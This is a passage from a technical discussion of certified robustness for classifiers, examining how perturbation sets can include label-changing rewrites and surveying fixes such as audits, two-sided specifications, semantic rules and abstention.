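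The bound on η is more likely to be too low if it is computed from the same labels used to pick the largest radius with a good result. Suppose the true η is 1 percent at each of ten radii, and readers label a separate sample of 299 rewrites for each. Any one sample has a 5 percent chance of containing no invalid rewrites, so the chance that at least one of the ten contains none is about 40 percent. The easiest solution is to choose the radius using one set of labels and then compute the bound from a fresh sample at that radius, which takes at least 299 more labels for a bound of 1 percent.

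*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of choice as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. Here, the hypothesis for each radius would be that η is 1 percent or more, and the developer may use any radius for which the test rejects it. The tests must account for the number of radii tried. If the developer splits a 5 percent error probability equally among ten radii, each radius needs 528 rewrites with none invalid.

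Testing the radii in a fixed order takes fewer labels. The developer starts with the smallest radius, tests each one at the full 5 percent level, and stops at the first failure. Each step then needs only 299 valid rewrites. The chance of approving any bad radius is still at most 5 percent, because the developer would have to approve the first bad one in the order before reaching any others.

A smaller radius leaves some real rewordings without a guarantee, and the audit still bounds only a rate.

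### Requiring correctness only on valid members

Instead of changing the set, the developer can narrow the claim:

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in S(x) with O(x') = O(x).

The narrower claim already holds for every input with an existing certificate, since f gives the same label to all of S(x). It avoids a false assurance about the invalid members, and it no longer treats a perfect classifier as failing when it correctly changes the label.

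To prove the claim for such a classifier, however, the verifier would need O to tell correct label changes from mistakes. A person can supply the missing labels. Whenever the verifier finds a member on which the prediction changes, the person reads it and removes it from the set if it is invalid. This is feasible for a list of five rewrites. If the set is a region of embeddings, the verifier will usually return a point that corresponds to no text, so the person cannot check it.

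### Stopping at the true class boundary

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, let the radius vary from input to input. They compare classifiers with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on the data. If every text has one correct label, the Bayes classifier agrees with O on practically all texts that occur. For each input x, they take the largest ball around x in which the Bayes classifier gives only one label. A classifier f passes at x if it labels x correctly and gives only one label throughout that ball. Because the ball stops at the true boundary between classes, the Bayes classifier fails only at inputs it mislabels.

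They illustrate the advantage with four points in the plane. Two points of different classes are 0.2 apart on the left, and two others are 1.1 apart on the right. The left pair limits any common radius to 0.1, although a classifier could leave a margin of 0.55 around each point on the right. A common radius that is too large can do much more damage. Chowdhury and Urner construct a case in which slightly exceeding the safe radius makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also replaces the fixed radius and aims for the most robust classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes classifier.

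Nobody knows the true boundary, so this repair needs the oracle as much as the previous one does. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that the loss can't easily be estimated from a sample, and they propose a substitute that uses a radius of cρ, where ρ is the distance from x to the nearest labelled example of another class. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples of different classes never overlap, because two such examples at distance d each have a radius of at most d/2.

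With text, the substitute can easily make the radius too large. Suppose the nearest negative review in the data differs from "the film was good" in all four words. With c = 1/2, the radius is two words, so the ball contains "the film was bad". An audit can help, because every invalid rewrite that readers find is a labelled example of another class, and adding it to the data shrinks the ball around the original text.

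More data would eventually solve the problem, but the amount needed may be impractical. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from these balls reaches any desired accuracy if the sample is large enough. The sample size in their theorem contains the factor 3^d · d^(d/2), where d is the number of coordinates. For the 30 coordinates in Casadio and colleagues' basic classifier, this factor is about 3 × 10^36. A much smaller sample may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

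Pang et al. (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, replace invariance with local equivariance, which means that the prediction should change where the correct label changes. They trained image classifiers to this standard and obtained top results on a public robustness benchmark. This definition is closer to what a user wants than one that requires a constant prediction, but certifying it would require knowing the correct label of every altered input.

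### Two-sided specifications

A developer who can't label every member of the set may still know in advance how some edits affect the correct label. A two-sided specification lists edits that must leave the prediction unchanged and others that must change it. A classifier that labels every text positive meets the first requirement but fails the second, so it can no longer receive a certificate on every input.

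The embedding check in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* applies this idea to the user's two lists of edits. It computes the selective gap,

Δ² = R²_sig − R²_inv,

where R²_inv is the largest squared distance from the original to a meaning-preserving edit and R²_sig is the smallest to a meaning-changing one. Suppose "the movie was good" lies at a squared distance of 0.04 from "the film was good", "I really enjoyed this film" at 0.30 and "the film was bad" at 0.12. The gap is 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18, so no ball around the original can include both paraphrases without including the negative review. If the developer drops the freer paraphrase, the gap becomes 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, and a ball with a squared radius of 0.1 separates the two lists. The certificate then covers less.

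The paper tests this on 209 short questions from the dataset HotpotQA, with up to 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each. The gap was positive for only 30 percent of the questions with an OpenAI embedding model and 20 percent with an open one. The embeddings mostly reflected the wording, and a negation may change only one or two words of a short question while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them. The OpenAI model's result varied widely with the type of edit. The gap was positive for 97 percent of questions when the paraphrases changed only details such as punctuation and the other edits swapped a name, but for 45 percent when the paraphrases were free and the other edits changed a single attribute, such as a date.

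On 64 longer paragraphs, the gap was positive for all 64 with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the open one. But the meaning-changing versions probably differed from the originals in more than the altered fact, which would have made them easier to separate. The median gap with the OpenAI model was 0.39, so for half of the paragraphs every meaning-changing version had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less with the original. Changing one fact in a passage of about 110 tokens should not move the embedding that far, since similarity fell only a little when Chiang and Lee replaced ten words.

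A positive gap also depends on the lists of edits. Adding an edit to either list can only reduce the gap or leave it the same, so a short list makes the test easier to pass. The user must also have sorted the edits correctly, an assumption the paper calls a paraphrase oracle.

Deleting words tests a classifier's sensitivity without new labels. A text with half its words missing usually contains less evidence, so the classifier should not become more confident in its prediction. If it does, it may be relying on a few words and ignoring the rest. The test is rough, since removing "perhaps" from "perhaps the best film of the year" may rightly raise confidence. A classifier that ignores its input would also pass, because its confidence never changes.

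### Rules that supply the new label

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that robustness to word substitutions covers too few of the ways language varies. Their alternative, semantic robustness, uses linguistic rules that may change the label. One such rule, shallow negation, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". Each rewrite changes the correct label from positive to negative. The rule excludes double negatives such as "it is false that the movie wasn't good", which would change the label back.

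Their definition requires average performance on the altered texts to be at least p − τ, where p is normal performance and τ is a small tolerance. If p is 0.90 (on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy) and τ is 0.05, the classifier must reach 0.85. Since the rule supplies a label for every text it produces, a developer could instead prove that the classifier gives each listed text its new label. This stricter guarantee would be sound as long as the rule never assigns a wrong label.

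Writing rules of this kind takes the most work. Software still has trouble negating arbitrary sentences, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska fill in templates, which produce reliable labels but a narrow range of sentences. They also suggest having a language model generate more varied examples for people to check. Those people would then serve as the oracle, so the developer would again depend on people reading rewrites, though perhaps fewer of them.

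### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can have an extra output, "abstain", that sends a text to a person or triggers a safe default. The claim is then that f gives each member of S(x) either its correct label or no label. Invalid members don't make this claim false if f abstains on all of them.

Merkli et al. (2022) point out in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* that image classifiers are often robust on inputs they get wrong, which creates a false sense of safety. They therefore train classifiers to be robust only where they are accurate, and have them abstain where they are not robust. By combining models this way, they raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.2 to 87.8 percent for very small perturbations, without losing ordinary accuracy.

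Abstaining whenever the classifier is not robust on S(x) gives the wrong result when S(x) contains invalid members. If S(x) contains both "the film was bad" and "the film was good", a classifier that correctly distinguishes them is not robust, so it abstains, while one that gives both the same label is robust on the pair, so it answers and gets one of them wrong. Abstention should depend on evidence about meaning, such as a known sentence of another class inside S(x).

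The selective gap could provide such evidence, and *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* suggests withholding or downgrading an output when the gap is not positive. With the paper's own lists of edits, that policy would affect 70 or 80 percent of the short questions. A classifier that always abstains is never wrong, so a developer should report the abstention rate along with the guarantee.

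Abstaining has little downside when there is a harmless default, such as having the chatbot say that it is a machine. Casadio and colleagues rely on this when they verify only regions for the class that the filter must not miss, so an invalid member can cause a false alarm but can't let a critical question through. The filter then has no guarantee on harmless messages, and the approach works only if false alarms are less harmful than missed critical questions.

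Retraining the classifier, for instance with balanced training, is not enough by itself. If the perturbation set for an input includes rewrites that change the correct label, a classifier that labels those rewrites correctly cannot be certified on that input.

### Validity checks in recent certified methods

Recent methods put more effort into meaningful alterations, but their experiments still don't establish that members of the certified set keep their labels. In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues group the random alterations by their embeddings and keep only the largest group, assuming that alterations with the original meaning will group together. This step and the method's similarity filter affect only the vote, not the set that the certificate covers. The experiments measure certified radius, resistance to attacks and running time.

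The mismatch is most obvious in their results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where the average certified radius was 1.16 words. If a problem says that Tom buys 3 apples, a certificate for one changed word also covers the version with 8 apples. It therefore certifies that the model gives the same answer to both, although the correct answers usually differ.

That claim is hard to believe of a model that can do arithmetic, and the proof appears to have a gap. It assumes that the two texts are altered identically whenever the random masking hides every changed word. But the method fills the masked positions with substitutes for the original words, and "3" and "8" can have different substitutes. Some of these certificates may therefore be mathematically false, in addition to covering problems with different answers.

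Niazi and colleagues tested their ellipsoids on a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. At the highest noise level in their main results, its certified accuracy was 86 percent, compared with 45 percent for ordinary smoothing. They describe the alterations as meaningful and list "altered smiles" among them. Altering a smile could change the correct label, and the main experiments include no human check of whether it did.

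The published pictures show random noise rather than the certified region, so they don't settle the matter. With 100 samples per image and an error probability of 0.001, the certified radius is at most about 1.5σ, where σ is the noise scale. A typical noise vector in about 500 dimensions is 22σ long, so the pictured faces lie far outside the certified ellipsoid. But at the highest noise level, the ellipsoid can extend up to 1.5 standard deviations in any one direction. If smiling is a main difference between neighbouring faces, that could be enough to remove a smile. Human labels for images at the edge of the ellipsoid, in the directions that affect the mouth, would show whether the smile disappears.
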